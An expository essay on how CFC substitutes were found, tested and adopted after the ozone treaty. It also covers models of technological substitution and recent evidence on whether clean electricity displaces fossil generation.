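The idea that DuPont had a breakthrough has a doubtful origin. Parson traces it to a 1993 article that drew on interviews with ICI executives, who claimed that DuPont had made a secret discovery and that the American government had used the treaty to give the company an advantage over its European rivals. Parson says the article repeated these claims uncritically. His description fits James Maxwell and Sanford Weiner's study of the British response to ozone depletion, published in the same journal that year. By 1997 Maxwell was more cautious. He and Briscoe wrote only that European producers had feared a breakthrough, and they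 described DuPont's progress on substitutes by 1986 as "limited".

### Dugoua's patent and article counts

Most of the evidence on both sides comes from participants, who had reasons to flatter themselves or suspect their rivals. Dugoua tried to settle the question by counting patents and scientific articles. She chose 14 molecules as the likely CFC substitutes, 12 from an industry-sponsored report of December 1988 on how such chemicals behave in the environment and two from histories of the treaty. She searched 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million articles for every known name of each molecule (HCFC-22 alone has 39 other names) and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one.

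The yearly counts stay roughly flat until 1987 and then climb steeply. But research in general might have expanded in the 1990s, so she needed chemicals that the treaty did not affect. She used hazardous air pollutants, a group defined in American law that includes benzene and formaldehyde. They have many industrial uses, as CFC substitutes do, but no connection to ozone. From this group she took the 28 chemicals whose counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987. Her first method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the effect of the treaty as:

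effect = (change in mentions of CFC substitutes) − (change in mentions of the control chemicals)

The estimated effect was about 21 extra patents a year for each substitute between 1988 and 1992, a rise of almost 400 per cent from the pre-treaty average of 5.4. For articles, it was about 13 extra a year between 1988 and 1995, a rise of 576 per cent from the earlier average of 2.2. She rounds the second percentage down to 500 in her summary.

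These figures count some documents several times. About 40 per cent of the patents mention more than one substitute, and a patent that lists five adds five to the total. Dugoua therefore made a second estimate that treats all 14 substitutes as a single molecule and counts each document once. No single pollutant matched the history of this combined molecule, so she compared it with a weighted mixture of pollutants that did, a technique called synthetic control. After 1987, the real count exceeded the mixture's by 84 patents and 49 articles a year.

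| Method | Rise in patents | Rise in articles |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison of before and after | 551% | 594% |
| Difference-in-differences | almost 400% | 500–576% |
| Synthetic control | about 135% | about 177% |

The smallest estimates are probably the best guide to the amount of new work, because they avoid the double counting. Even by these estimates, patenting more than doubled. Both methods show a statistically significant rise in patents from 1989. The rise in articles becomes significant in 1990 with the first method and in 1992 with the second. A delay of two years or more is plausible, since companies must do the research before they can patent it.

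The percentages come from the version of the study dated 18 June 2023. The *Review of Economics and Statistics* accepted Dugoua's article three days later and published it in 2025, so the percentages are unlikely to have changed much. The published abstract has the same conclusion without figures, and an earlier abstract by Dugoua has the same 400 and 500 per cent.

It is less certain that the treaty caused the whole increase. The control chemicals would show a general boom in chemical research, but they can't separate the treaty's effect from that of other news about ozone. The March 1988 report and DuPont's announcement both came between the treaty and the first significant rise. So did the early moves towards a complete ban, which would have encouraged companies to invest even if the 1987 terms had not. Dugoua tested whether consumer pressure was responsible by looking at six substitutes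 with only industrial uses that the public never sees. Patents rose sharply for almost all of them too. But a company that sells only to factories can still read a scientific report and expect stricter rules, so this test doesn't rule out the effect of the other ozone news.

### Whether firms hid finished inventions

Dugoua also found evidence that companies had not finished inventing the substitutes by the early 1980s and kept them secret until the treaty gave them a market. If they had, she reasoned, they would have rushed to file patents after September 1987, before rivals working on the same molecules did. Instead, her monthly patent counts rose only gradually over the next two years. She adds, following Parson's history, that companies would have struggled to keep a usable product secret because they had to test it with customers.

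Her evidence is consistent with some companies having had a head start. Within weeks of the treaty, DuPont and Allied, the two most active companies, applied for some patents that later inventors cited heavily. But most of their patents came after 1989. Of the companies that patented substitutes after the treaty, 87 per cent had not done so before, and these newcomers filed 43 per cent of the patents. The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* described one researcher at Petroferm who had worked mainly for the oil business before moving to CFC solvents.

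The test is better at ruling out a finished product than a half-finished process, because a company could work out in private how to make a chemical and file its patents in stages, or never file some of them. DuPont's budget is better evidence that it had no complete solution. According to trade press figures in Falkner, DuPont committed over $30 million to finding alternatives in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. Some of this may have gone into scaling up what it already knew, but it is a lot to spend if the company already had a solution.

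Patent counts have other limits. A patent can mention a substitute without improving it, and some of the most cited patents in Dugoua's collection are for medical inhalers that use HFC-134a as a propellant. Companies also have more reason to patent an idea once it has a market, so patents can increase faster than research does. Patent counts don't show whether a substitute worked or what it cost. Because Dugoua searched for particular molecules, she would also miss manufacturers that learned to make circuit boards without cleaning them.

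The patent counts are much better evidence that work on substitutes increased greatly after the treaty than that little happened before it. The counts were flat before 1987. They did not fall noticeably when the producers closed their programmes around 1981, although DuPont alone had spent tens of millions of dollars. Evidently a good deal of research can take place without much effect on these counts.

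### The dispute between Parson and Pielke

Parson holds that the advances that proved the alternatives workable all came after governments had decided on the 50 per cent cut, and that the threat of the cut motivated them. He describes many separate advances from early 1988 onwards, each for a particular chemical in a particular use. A DuPont executive later gave Trellis a similar account, saying that there had been no "silver bullet". Parson's 2011 workshop slides, *Environmental Regulation and Technological Innovation*, list the belief that the set of technological options is fixed among the persistent myths about regulation.

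Pielke replied in *The Technological Egg and Regulatory Chicken* that Parson had gone much too far. He pointed to the 1980 process patent, more than 20 DuPont patent applications around the time of the treaty, and a 1988 remark by the head of DuPont's CFC division about "a billion-pound market". In Pielke's view, DuPont backed regulation because it saw an opportunity that would not have existed without substitutes.

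Some of the objections in Pielke's reply do not apply to what Parson wrote. Pielke attributes to Parson the view that science alone led to regulation, but the sentence he quotes is about why industry accepted a possible freeze in August 1986. Parson himself says that hopeful talk about substitutes helped the negotiations a little. Pielke also argues that Parson's account implies that companies began work no earlier than 1986 and succeeded within three years, which would make the problem technically trivial. This does not follow, because Parson's account includes the research of the 1970s.

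Pielke's broader point is harder to dismiss, because when the treaty prompted companies to work on substitutes, they already had a short list of molecules and, in at least one case, a patented process. That probably explains why DuPont could go from restarting its research in 1986 to promising commercial production of HFC-134a in 1990. This speed is weak evidence that a rule would work as fast where researchers have no candidates.

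Pielke favours a middle position, which he takes from the political scientist Karen Litfin's book *Ozone Discourses*. Litfin described a chicken-and-egg situation in which there could be no substitutes without regulation, but many people thought there could be no regulation without the promise of substitutes. Pielke and Betsill developed a similar view in a 1998 article, in which progress on alternatives and incremental regulation each made the other easier. The promise that helped in 1986 was DuPont's estimate that it could probably make some alternatives work, which had not changed since 1979.

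The move from halving CFCs to ending them followed the same pattern. Falkner argues that corporate decisions did more than science or politics to make a complete phase-out thinkable, and he objects to accounts in which governments simply force technology on companies. DuPont endorsed a phase-out more than two years before governments agreed to one in London. Hoechst, the largest German producer, promised in April 1989 to stop making CFCs by 1995, and the German government then pressed the rest of the European Community to move faster.

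But these companies were also responding to governments. Maxwell and Briscoe say that DuPont's managers expected the March 1988 findings to bring stricter rules soon. Hoechst first supported an eventual phase-out in December 1988, after a German parliamentary commission called for a 95 per cent cut. Both companies made their promises before they had replacements for every use, and governments relied on those promises. When President George Bush announced in 1989 that the United States would end CFC use by 2000, he added "provided that safe substitutes are available". DuPont did not expect to begin commercial production of HFC-134a until the end of 1990.

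## How the CFC replacements were found, tested and put into use

Before HFC-134a could be used in home refrigerators, chemists had to choose it, toxicologists had to test it on animals for years, and engineers had to build plants to make it and adapt the refrigerators to it. Some users of CFCs avoided most of this work. Electronics companies changed how they soldered, and a struggling East German factory filled its refrigerators with much the same gases used in camping stoves.

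### Narrowing the field

CFCs were themselves found through a systematic search. *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* (McLinden and Huber, 2020) describes how Thomas Midgley and two colleagues set out to replace the toxic and flammable gases in early household refrigerators. They began with the periodic table and crossed out the metals, whose compounds do not evaporate easily, and the noble gases, which boil at extremely low temperatures. They also crossed out the elements whose compounds are mostly toxic or unstable. That left carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, sulphur, hydrogen, fluorine, chlorine and bromine. From these they arrived at compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, including CFC-12, which went into commercial production in 1931.

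Chemists looking for a replacement in the 1980s could start from CFC-12, a carbon atom with two chlorine and two fluorine atoms attached. As Dugoua explains, replacing one chlorine with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. Only 31 HCFCs and 11 HFCs are possible with no more than two carbon atoms, counting versions that differ only in their three-dimensional arrangement as one. Most larger molecules boil at temperatures too high for a household refrigerator.

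Most of these 42 molecules have some other defect. Hydrogen lets a molecule break down in the lower atmosphere, but too much of it makes a gas flammable. Chlorine suppresses burning but damages ozone, and heavily chlorinated molecules tend to be more toxic. Fluorine makes a molecule more stable, but one with a lot of fluorine and little hydrogen can stay in the air for a very long time. The table shows these trade-offs in some of the candidates.

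| Molecule | Formula | Boiling point | Main difficulty in replacing CFC-12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | CCl₂F₂ | −30 °C | (the original) |
| HCFC-22 | CHClF₂ | −41 °C | Some ozone damage, higher pressure |
| HFC-32 | CH₂F₂ | −52 °C | Burns |
| HFC-23 | CHF₃ | −82 °C | Far too volatile |
| HFC-125 | CF₃CHF₂ | −48 °C | Too volatile |
| HCFC-123 | CF₃CHCl₂ | 28 °C | Not volatile enough, some ozone damage |
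| HFC-134a | CF₃CH₂F | −26 °C | Needs a different oil |

HCFC-22 looked attractive because companies already made it in bulk. Dugoua says its toxicity severely limited its use outside foams. This is hard to reconcile with McLinden and Huber's account that HCFC-22 was widely used in air conditioners from the late 1950s. Its higher pressure seems a more likely obstacle to using it in refrigerators designed for CFC-12.

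In 1987 McLinden and his colleague David Didion checked whether the chemical companies had overlooked anything better. They worked at the National Bureau of Standards, the American government's measurement laboratory. They ranked what a refrigerant needs, putting stability inside the machine first because a fluid that decomposes in use is no good whatever its other properties. Health, safety and environmental effects came next, followed by how efficiently the fluid moves heat. They then applied simple thermal criteria to 860 industrial chemicals, which left 51 candidates. All but two consisted entirely of Midgley's eight elements.

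The two researchers concluded that the most promising molecules were HCFCs and HFCs with one or two carbon atoms. They judged HFC-134a a good replacement for CFC-12 in car air conditioners, and HCFC-123 a good replacement for CFC-11 in some of the large machines that cool buildings. The producers already had both on their lists, but according to McLinden and Huber, the study was valuable because it gave the refrigeration industry confidence in them.

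Later searches found little to add. A Japanese programme in the early 1990s considered 500 compounds, synthesised 70 and studied three in detail, but a 1998 review found nothing that could compete with the HFCs. From 2012 McLinden and other researchers searched a database of more than 60 million chemical structures. They limited the molecule's size and the elements it could contain, which left 184,000. Screening these by estimated warming effect and critical temperature, above which a gas cannot be condensed, left 138. Checks on stability, toxicity and performance reduced the list to 29, most of them already familiar. Calm and Didion, in *Trade-offs in refrigerant selections*, also thought an ideal refrigerant was extremely unlikely to be discovered.

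The 1987 study too quickly rejected molecules with a double bond between carbon atoms as too unstable. One of these, HFO-1234yf, later became a candidate to replace HFC-134a in cars, and its instability makes it break down quickly in the air. Researchers can miss a good substitute if they treat a preference as a requirement, as the chemical companies also did with flammability.

### Joint testing by competitors

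A chemical that doesn't harm the ozone layer could still be toxic to people. One researcher had investigated HCFC-123 as an anaesthetic in 1946, so there was reason to ask how breathing it every day would affect workers. *Toxicity Testing of Alternatives*, by Derelanko, a toxicologist at the chemical company Allied-Signal, describes how producers studied the question together.

A company normally tests a new chemical with short, cheap studies first and leaves the long ones until it has a better idea of whether the product will sell. Because limits on CFCs were approaching, producers had to begin the long studies early, before anyone was making most of the candidates in quantity. Derelanko reports that there was sometimes too little of the chemical for a long test, and that making enough cost more than the test itself. Only a limited number of laboratories could expose animals to a gas for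 months, and every company would have wanted them at the same time.

The producers therefore formed the Program for Alternative Fluorocarbon Toxicity Testing (PAFT), which began in 1987. Derelanko counted 15 member companies, and a later summary, *Industry's cooperative effort to test the health and safety*, reported 17. The Scientist's *Industry Briefs* named eight that agreed to share tests of HCFC-141b: DuPont, Akzo, Allied-Signal, Atochem, Daikin, ISC Chemicals, Pennwalt and Solvay. They were competing to sell the substitutes but hoped to shorten toxicity testing for everybody and have results on HCFC-141b in five years.

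The programme began with HFC-134a and HCFC-123, then took on HCFC-141b, HCFC-124, HFC-125, the closely related solvents HCFC-225ca and HCFC-225cb, and HFC-32. Toxicologists studied the effects of a single large dose, as in an accidental release, and whether the chemicals caused mutations or birth defects. They also exposed animals to the chemicals repeatedly, in some studies for their whole lives, and looked for cancer. Because some people who sniffed CFC aerosols had died of disturbed heart rhythms, the toxicologists tested whether each gas made dogs' hearts more sensitive to adrenaline.

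Sharing results could expose companies' secret manufacturing processes, since each process left different impurities in the gas. The members therefore sent lists of their likely impurities to an independent accounting firm, which combined the lists before the toxicologists saw them, so nobody could work out a rival's process.

By the time Derelanko wrote, more than 15 laboratories had carried out over 100 tests. He put the cost at $3 million to $5 million per compound and the companies' total commitment at about $25 million. None of the first five chemicals had failed, though workers' exposure to HCFC-123 would have to be kept lower than their exposure to CFC-11, which it replaced. He warned that the unfinished lifetime studies could bring further restrictions. PAFT finished almost all its work by late 1995.

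A second joint programme, the Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study (AFEAS), studied what the gases would do after they escaped. In July 1990 a minister told the UK Parliament that it was examining their effects on ozone and global warming, and how they would break down. The programme's 1989 report concentrated on eight HCFCs and HFCs. According to AFEAS, 52 scientists wrote or checked reviews of the evidence and met in Boulder, Colorado, in May 1989 to agree on conclusions. Robert Watson of NASA chaired the meeting. Summaries went into the United Nations scientific assessment that August.

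The companies that paid for both programmes stood to profit from favourable results. The outside reviewers and chairman gave the environmental study some protection against bias. In the toxicity programme, the companies' own toxicologists ran the work, but each company had a reason to want accurate results, because all of them would sell the same chemicals and face the same claims if workers fell ill.

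### Making HFC-134a and changing the machine

CFC-12 is fairly simple to make from carbon tetrachloride and hydrogen fluoride. HFC-134a takes an extra stage. The method in the European Patent Office's *Process for the preparation of 1,1,1,2-tetra-fluoroethane* (1991), an application by ICI, starts from trichloroethylene, a common degreasing solvent, and reacts it with hydrogen fluoride twice:

C₂HCl₃ + 3HF → CF₃CH₂Cl + 2HCl

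CF₃CH₂Cl + HF → CF₃CH₂F + HCl

The first reaction adds three fluorine atoms and leaves one chlorine. The second replaces that chlorine with fluorine, which is harder because the chlorine does not come off easily. Even with a good catalyst, much of the intermediate does not react, so the plant has to separate it and send it through again.

*Meeting the Challenge* (Lee-Mortimer, 1994) reports that ICI began its programme to replace CFCs in 1987 and had opened an HFC-134a plant at Runcorn in north-west England by the end of 1990. So the first plants were ready before PAFT had finished testing. If the lifetime studies had found a serious danger, the companies would have lost far more than the cost of the tests. Tim Wallington, a chemist at Ford who studied how HFC-134a breaks down in the air, put the investment in the chemical "on the order of a billion dollars" in The Scientist's *Atmospheric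 Chemistry*.

DuPont considered leaving the business altogether, according to the German refrigeration magazine Die Kälte. The magazine says that leaving would have made commercial sense and that DuPont stayed for ethical reasons, but the high prices DuPont expected to charge for substitutes suggest that it stayed for profit.

The first plants produced very little. The table shows world production by the companies that reported to AFEAS, using figures published by the UNFCCC, the United Nations' climate change body.

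| | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFC-134a, thousand tonnes | 0.2 | 2.2 | 6.4 | 26.5 | 50.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 | 101.9 |

Production of HFC-134a quadrupled in 1993, just before the first Copenhagen limit took effect. Customers had little use for large amounts of it until they had changed their machines.

Oil was the main problem in switching refrigerators from CFC-12 to HFC-134a. Some of a compressor's oil always escapes into the pipes with the refrigerant. Mineral oil dissolved in CFC-12 and returned with it to the compressor. It does not dissolve in HFC-134a, so it can settle in the cold pipes, slowing the flow of heat and leaving the compressor short of lubrication.

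Manufacturers turned to synthetic oils called polyol esters, which do mix with HFC-134a. These oils absorb water from the air, and the water can break them down into acids, so factories had to keep parts much drier and cleaner during assembly. Chlorine from CFC-12 had also helped protect the compressor's moving parts from wear, so the new oil had to provide more of that protection. Engineers had to adjust compressors because HFC-134a carries slightly less heat per stroke at refrigerator temperatures. McLinden and Huber mention extensive research to find rubber seals and hoses that the new refrigerants would not damage, and to measure the fluids' basic properties.

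In 1987, McLinden expected the replacements to involve compromises. Looking back, he and Huber think the industry did not compromise on toxicity or flammability, and that equipment redesigned for the new refrigerants often used less energy than it had with CFCs. They consider the HFCs entirely satisfactory replacements, though HFC-134a turned out to be a problem for the climate.

Redesigning equipment could even be preferable to using a close match. When governments later began to phase out HCFC-22 too, no single suitable fluid had the same properties, so companies mixed HFCs. One mixture, R-407C, behaved much like HCFC-22. Another, R-410A, came to dominate small air conditioners, even though its higher working pressure required different equipment.

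### Cleaning circuit boards without CFCs

Electronics companies used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards after soldering. To make molten solder stick to metal, they applied flux, a chemical that dissolves the oxide on the surface. Flux left on the board can corrode it or let current leak between its connections. CFC-113 dissolved the leftover flux without harming plastic parts and then evaporated.

A company could keep this cleaning step but use a different solvent, such as the one Petroferm and AT&T announced in 1988. It could use a water-soluble flux and wash the boards with water. Or it could use a flux that leaves so little residue that the boards need no washing, sometimes soldering in nitrogen to keep out the oxygen that makes flux necessary.

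With the last method, the company no longer has to buy solvent, run cleaning machines or dispose of the waste, so it has a reason to change even without a ban, provided that the boards prove just as reliable. Doubts about reliability were probably why so many companies had not tried it sooner. A board can pass inspection and fail two years later, and such failures could easily cost more than the company saved on solvent. The prospect of losing CFC-113 made it worthwhile for companies to run reliability tests.

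The change also required different knowledge from the search for HFC-134a. A chemical company can list molecules that resemble CFC-113, but recognizing that the circuit boards may not need cleaning requires knowledge of soldering.

### The Greenpeace refrigerator

A household refrigerator usually contained two CFCs. CFC-12 carried the heat and CFC-11 formed the bubbles in the insulating foam. According to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Review of CFC and HFC-free refrigerators worldwide*, household refrigerators used about 40,000 tonnes of the two in 1990. Chemical producers expected manufacturers to replace both with HCFCs and HFCs. Greenpeace objected that these would still harm the ozone layer or the climate.

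Hydrocarbons such as propane and butane do little to deplete ozone or warm the climate, and engineers had known for decades that they worked as refrigerants. In 1922 a company advertised propane as the "odorless safety refrigerant", since the usual alternatives were toxic and often flammable as well. But once non-flammable CFCs were available, safety codes began to require non-flammability, which had earlier been only desirable. McLinden and Huber note that current American standards in practice limit equipment for many uses to non-flammable, low-toxicity refrigerants.

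The danger depends a good deal on the amount of gas. Greenpeace's *Greenfreeze* (1993) proposed a refrigerator with no more than 20 grams of propane and isobutane, a form of butane. Neither gas can burn below roughly 40 grams per cubic metre of air. If all 20 grams leaked and spread through a small kitchen of 20 cubic metres, the concentration would be 1 gram per cubic metre, about a fortieth of that level. A leak into the closed cabinet is more dangerous, because 20 grams in a fifth of a cubic metre can ignite. Designers therefore have to keep anything that might make a spark out of the cabinet.

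Greenpeace learned of the idea in early 1992 from scientists in Dortmund and took it to the large German manufacturers. According to GIZ, the German development agency, only an East German company, DKK Scharfenstein, showed interest. The company, later renamed Foron, had little to lose. The Los Angeles Times' *Case Study* reports that it had lost about $56 million in 1991 and that the Treuhand, the agency privatising East German industry, had failed to find a buyer. In July 1992 Greenpeace paid it $17,000 for ten prototypes. A week later, the Treuhand announced it would close the company.

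Foron's engineers hurried to finish the prototypes and called a press conference, which the Treuhand tried to stop. The chief executive threatened to unveil the refrigerator and resign in front of the cameras. The Treuhand backed down, and investors bought the company in January 1993. Greenpeace meanwhile persuaded people to order refrigerators that did not yet exist. Down To Earth's *Freezing the green fridge* reported more than 43,000 orders while the company was still under threat, and Greenpeace's *Greenfreeze* (2024) puts the eventual total at 70,000, enough to justify refitting the factory.

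Foron's refrigerator went on sale in March 1993 for about $400. Seven West German manufacturers warned 17,000 dealers that it wasted electricity and could set kitchens on fire. The warnings mostly gave Foron publicity, and its rivals soon began making hydrocarbon refrigerators. Down To Earth's *The Greenfreeze revolution* (1993) reported that Foron had sold 100,000 between March and September, and that all the German manufacturers were switching to environmentally friendlier chemicals.

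The historian Sylvia Wölfel notes that the first models used CFC-free polystyrene insulation, which West German manufacturers considered obsolete. East Germany had kept using it because of shortages. The Open University's *Working with our environment* describes other hydrocarbon refrigerators with foam insulation blown with cyclopentane, also a hydrocarbon, so that neither the cooling nor the insulation required a fluorocarbon.

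The chemical producers had little reason to develop any of this. Preisendanz, one of the Dortmund scientists, told a United Nations magazine in 1996 that nobody could patent the mixture because it consisted of two common gases, propane and isobutane. NBC New York's *Climate-Friendly Greenfreezers Come to the United States* quotes him as saying that the chemical industry had looked only for "substances they could patent". This is a little unfair, since HFC-134a was also an old molecule, which chemists had described by 1936. But producers could patent ways of making HFC-134a, and competing with them took an expensive plant, whereas anyone could buy propane and isobutane.

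Greenpeace's $17,000 is not comparable with the billion dollars invested in HFC-134a, because it did not pay for refitting Foron's factory and the work it funded built on decades of experience with hydrocarbons. The design also suited a sealed machine that holds very little gas. Cars and large buildings need much more refrigerant, and a car's air conditioner leaks more and can be damaged in a crash. HFC-134a was a safer choice for these uses with the equipment of the early 1990s.

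### How much the new chemicals replaced

McFarland, one of the two DuPont scientists whose advice had led the company to give up CFCs, estimated during the phase-out that HCFCs and HFCs were the only viable alternatives for about 40 per cent of CFC demand. Conservation and other replacements, such as pump sprays and water-based cleaning, would account for the other 60 per cent. His estimate was a forecast, and his employer sold fluorocarbons. He also assumed that existing safety requirements would stay in place, so the 40 per cent probably included household refrigerators, for which hydrocarbons soon proved suitable.

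Companies had made as much as 400,000 tonnes of CFC-12 a year. In 1997, the year after production for most uses was supposed to end in industrialised countries, the companies that reported their production made about a quarter of that amount of HFC-134a. This rough comparison understates how much of the old demand fluorocarbons still met, because HCFCs also replaced some CFC-12, owners of old machines could still use recycled or stockpiled CFC-12, and developing countries were still allowed to make it. But much of the old demand, including most of the demand for aerosols, had shifted to something other than a fluorocarbon or had disappeared.

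Dugoua calculates that the production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade. She attributes the rapid early decline to cheap measures such as recycling. HFC-134a must have contributed very little to that decline, because five years after the treaty the reporting companies were making only 6,400 tonnes of it a year.

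## Why a substitute does not remove the old technology by itself

Companies adopted the CFC substitutes while a treaty was lowering the legal limit on CFCs. Most new technologies compete with old ones without such a limit. Many win most of the market anyway, in a pattern regular enough that forecasters have a formula for it. But the formula describes market share, and an old technology can lose share while people use as much of it as ever.

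### The logistic model

John Fisher and Robert Pry, two American researchers, published the formula in 1971 after collecting data on products that had replaced older ones. Let f be the new product's share of the market, so that the old product has 1 − f. Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, shows that their model amounts to a straight line:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = b × (t − t₀)

Here t is the year, t₀ is the year in which the new product reaches half the market, and b is the slope. The fraction f/(1 − f) is the new product's share divided by the old one's. It is 1/9 when the new product has 10 per cent of the market and 9 when it has 90 per cent. Between those points its logarithm rises by ln 81, or about 4.4, so with a slope of 0.44 a year, going from 10 to 90 per cent takes about ten years. The new product's share follows an S-shaped curve called a logistic. It goes from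 10 to 25 per cent in the first two and a half years, reaches 50 per cent after five, and rises more slowly again towards the end.

Fisher and Pry fitted this line to 17 substitutions. Peterka's list of them includes these:

| New technology | Old technology | Years from 10% to 90% | Year of reaching 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic oxygen steel furnace | Open-hearth furnace | 10.5 | 1968 |
| Plastic in cars | Metal in cars | 16 | 1981 |
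| Organic insecticides | Inorganic insecticides | 19 | 1946 |
| Water-based house paint | Oil-based house paint | 43 | 1967 |
| Synthetic rubber | Natural rubber | 58 | 1956 |

The fit was very good for most of the substitutions. The main exception was synthetic rubber, whose share departed from the fitted line during the Second World War, when a large effort supported the switch. The list includes only substitutions that were already well under way, so it cannot show how often a promising product stalls. Plastic in cars did stall. Fisher and Pry put its halfway point ten years into the future, but most car bodies are still metal.

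Peterka explains the straight line by assuming that an established technology has to pay for its own growth. The technology with lower production costs has more money left to invest, so it expands faster than its rival. In this model, nobody needs to ban the old product if the new one is cheaper to make, but the model doesn't account for harm to third parties.

A better technology can also fail to replace the old one. Zeppini, Frenken and Kupers (2014), in *Thresholds Models of Technological Transitions*, treat Fisher and Pry's model as the special case in which the better technology always wins. In many markets a technology becomes more useful as more people use it, because they share fuel stations, spare parts and trained mechanics. Suppose there are 100 users, each technology gains 1 in value for every person using it, and the new one is better by 20. While everyone uses the old technology,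 it gains 100 from its users, which outweighs the new one's advantage of 20, so nobody wants to switch first. The two become equally attractive only once 40 people have switched, and after that the rest follow. A government can sometimes get a market past that point by making many people switch at once.

### How a losing technology can keep growing

The amount of the old technology in use is its share multiplied by the size of the whole market. In the logistic model, the old share shrinks at a rate of b × f a year. If the market grows at a rate g, use of the old technology changes at a rate of

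g − b × f

so it keeps growing until f exceeds g/b. With a slope of 0.44 and a market growing by 3 per cent a year, use of the old technology starts to fall when the new one has only 7 per cent of the market. But with a slope of 0.1, which means a takeover of 44 years, it keeps growing until the new technology has 30 per cent. In the 13 or 14 years it takes the newcomer to get from 10 to 30 per cent, the old technology's share drops from 90 to 70 per cent while its use rises by about a sixth.

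The curve also never quite reaches 100 per cent. Going from 90 to 99 per cent takes another five and a half years at the faster slope and 24 at the slower one. The last few per cent matter little for CFCs, but they matter a great deal for a technology with which a single remaining user can do all the damage.

g may also depend on the substitute. Cheap new supply can lead people to use more in total, so that part of it adds to the old technology instead of replacing it. Displacement is the amount by which use of the old technology falls for each unit of the new one. A displacement of 1 means full replacement, and 0 means that use of the old technology does not fall.

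### York's estimate for electricity

Electricity should be an easy case for substitution, because a kilowatt-hour from a dam runs a refrigerator as well as one from a coal plant. In *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?*, York (2012) used data on up to 132 countries from 1960 to 2009 to measure how fossil generation per head changed when non-fossil generation per head rose. He compared each country with itself over time and removed the effects of events that touched every country in the same year, such as a change in world energy prices. He also adjusted for income per head, on the assumption that richer people use more energy.

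York found a displacement of 0.089, which means that, on average, a country had to add more than 11 kilowatt-hours of non-fossil electricity to cut fossil electricity by one. When he controlled for urbanisation, manufacturing and the age of the population, the estimate changed only slightly, to 0.079. For all energy, including fuel for heating and transport, the estimates were 0.128 and 0.219. He found no significant difference between decades, or between richer and poorer countries.

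York also estimated the effect of each source of electricity separately. When he controlled only for income, each unit of nuclear power displaced 0.221 units of fossil electricity, and each unit of hydropower displaced 0.099. He detected no displacement from wind, solar and the other renewables, but he treated this last result cautiously because these sources made up less than 4 per cent of non-fossil energy at the time.

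There are good reasons to think that York's figures understate how much fossil generation the alternatives displace. Income is only a rough guide to the demand for electricity. A country that is electrifying its homes and factories unusually fast will probably build both dams and coal plants, and the comparison then makes the dams look useless even if the country would have built more coal plants without them. Industries can also move to where power is cheap, as aluminium smelters do with hydropower, so a new dam may lead to a coal plant closing in another country while fossil generation at home stays the same. Exports cause a similar problem because York measured the electricity each country produced, not what it consumed.

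Some of the shortfall may still be real. York attributes it to existing infrastructure and the political power of the fossil-fuel industry. He argues that directly suppressing fossil fuels, for example with a carbon tax, would probably reduce their use much more than only building alternatives. He does not conclude that alternatives are useless, and a society that gives up fossil fuels needs other energy. He also allows that displacement might be higher in places with explicit policies to cut emissions, such as California.

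Sikirica (2024), in *Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?*, repeated the analysis with a different statistical method and data on 146 countries up to 2021. She again found only partial displacement. Displacement was higher on average in countries in the middle ranks of the world economy than in the dominant ones, which she takes as evidence that existing fossil-fuel infrastructure matters.

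### Cheap solar power and the first signs of decline

Almost all of York's data come from a time when solar power was expensive. Governments and researchers had supported it for decades as a deliberate substitute for fossil fuels, and their support helped bring its price down. Sandberg gives the usual rule of thumb that the price of a solar module falls by about 20 per cent each time the total quantity ever shipped doubles. After ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, the price is about 11 per cent of what it was (0.8¹⁰). Lower prices bring more sales, which lead to the next doubling. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, which AP quotes, renewables are now "the cheapest source of new electricity in most markets".

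Solar farms can make up nearly all new power stations long before they force many old coal plants to close. Somebody who needs another power station compares the full cost of a solar farm with the full cost of a coal plant. But the owner of an existing coal plant has already paid for it, and will keep running it as long as the electricity sells for more than the cost of fuel and wages.

The figures for 2025 fit this description. They come from the *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the energy think tank Ember, as reported by Argus Media and in PV Tech's *Global solar generation met three-quarters of new power demand in 2025*. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.

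| | Change in 2025, terawatt-hours |
|---|---|
| World electricity demand | +849 |
| Solar generation | +636 |
| All clean generation, including solar | +887 |
| Fossil generation | −38 |

Fossil generation fell by 0.2 per cent. It had also not grown in four other years this century, but Ember considers this the first fall caused by a structural shift towards clean power rather than by an economic crisis or another one-off event (Lempriere, 2026, *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for 'first time ever'*).

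In 2025 clean generation rose by 887 terawatt-hours and fossil generation fell by 38. Dividing the fall by the rise gives a displacement of 4 per cent. But if demand would have grown just as much without the new clean plants, fossil plants would have had to supply all of that growth, and the displacement was 100 per cent. York's method is meant to find the figure between these two by allowing for the growth of demand. Applied to 2025, his estimate of 0.089 would mean that 91 per cent of the new clean electricity, or about 808 terawatt-hours, went to uses that would not have existed without it. Demand would then have grown by only 41 terawatt-hours if nobody had built the clean plants. That is hard to believe of a growing world economy, so York's average is probably a poor guide to how much fossil generation solar power displaces now.

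But even when clean power meets all new demand, the old plants keep running. If solar power, other clean sources and demand all grew in 2026 as they did in 2025, fossil generation would fall by only about 1 per cent. Ember's *From OECD to emerging markets* reports that fossil generation has peaked in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, most of which are closing coal plants. Fossil generation has also begun to fall in some major emerging economies.

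There is less progress outside the electricity sector, and electricity is only about a fifth of final energy use. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Clean electricity supplied 40% of new energy demand in 2025* (2026) attributes the other 60 per cent to fossil fuels. Over the past decade, wind and solar power grew fivefold, while coal use grew by 6 per cent, oil use by 9 per cent and gas use by 21 per cent, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*.

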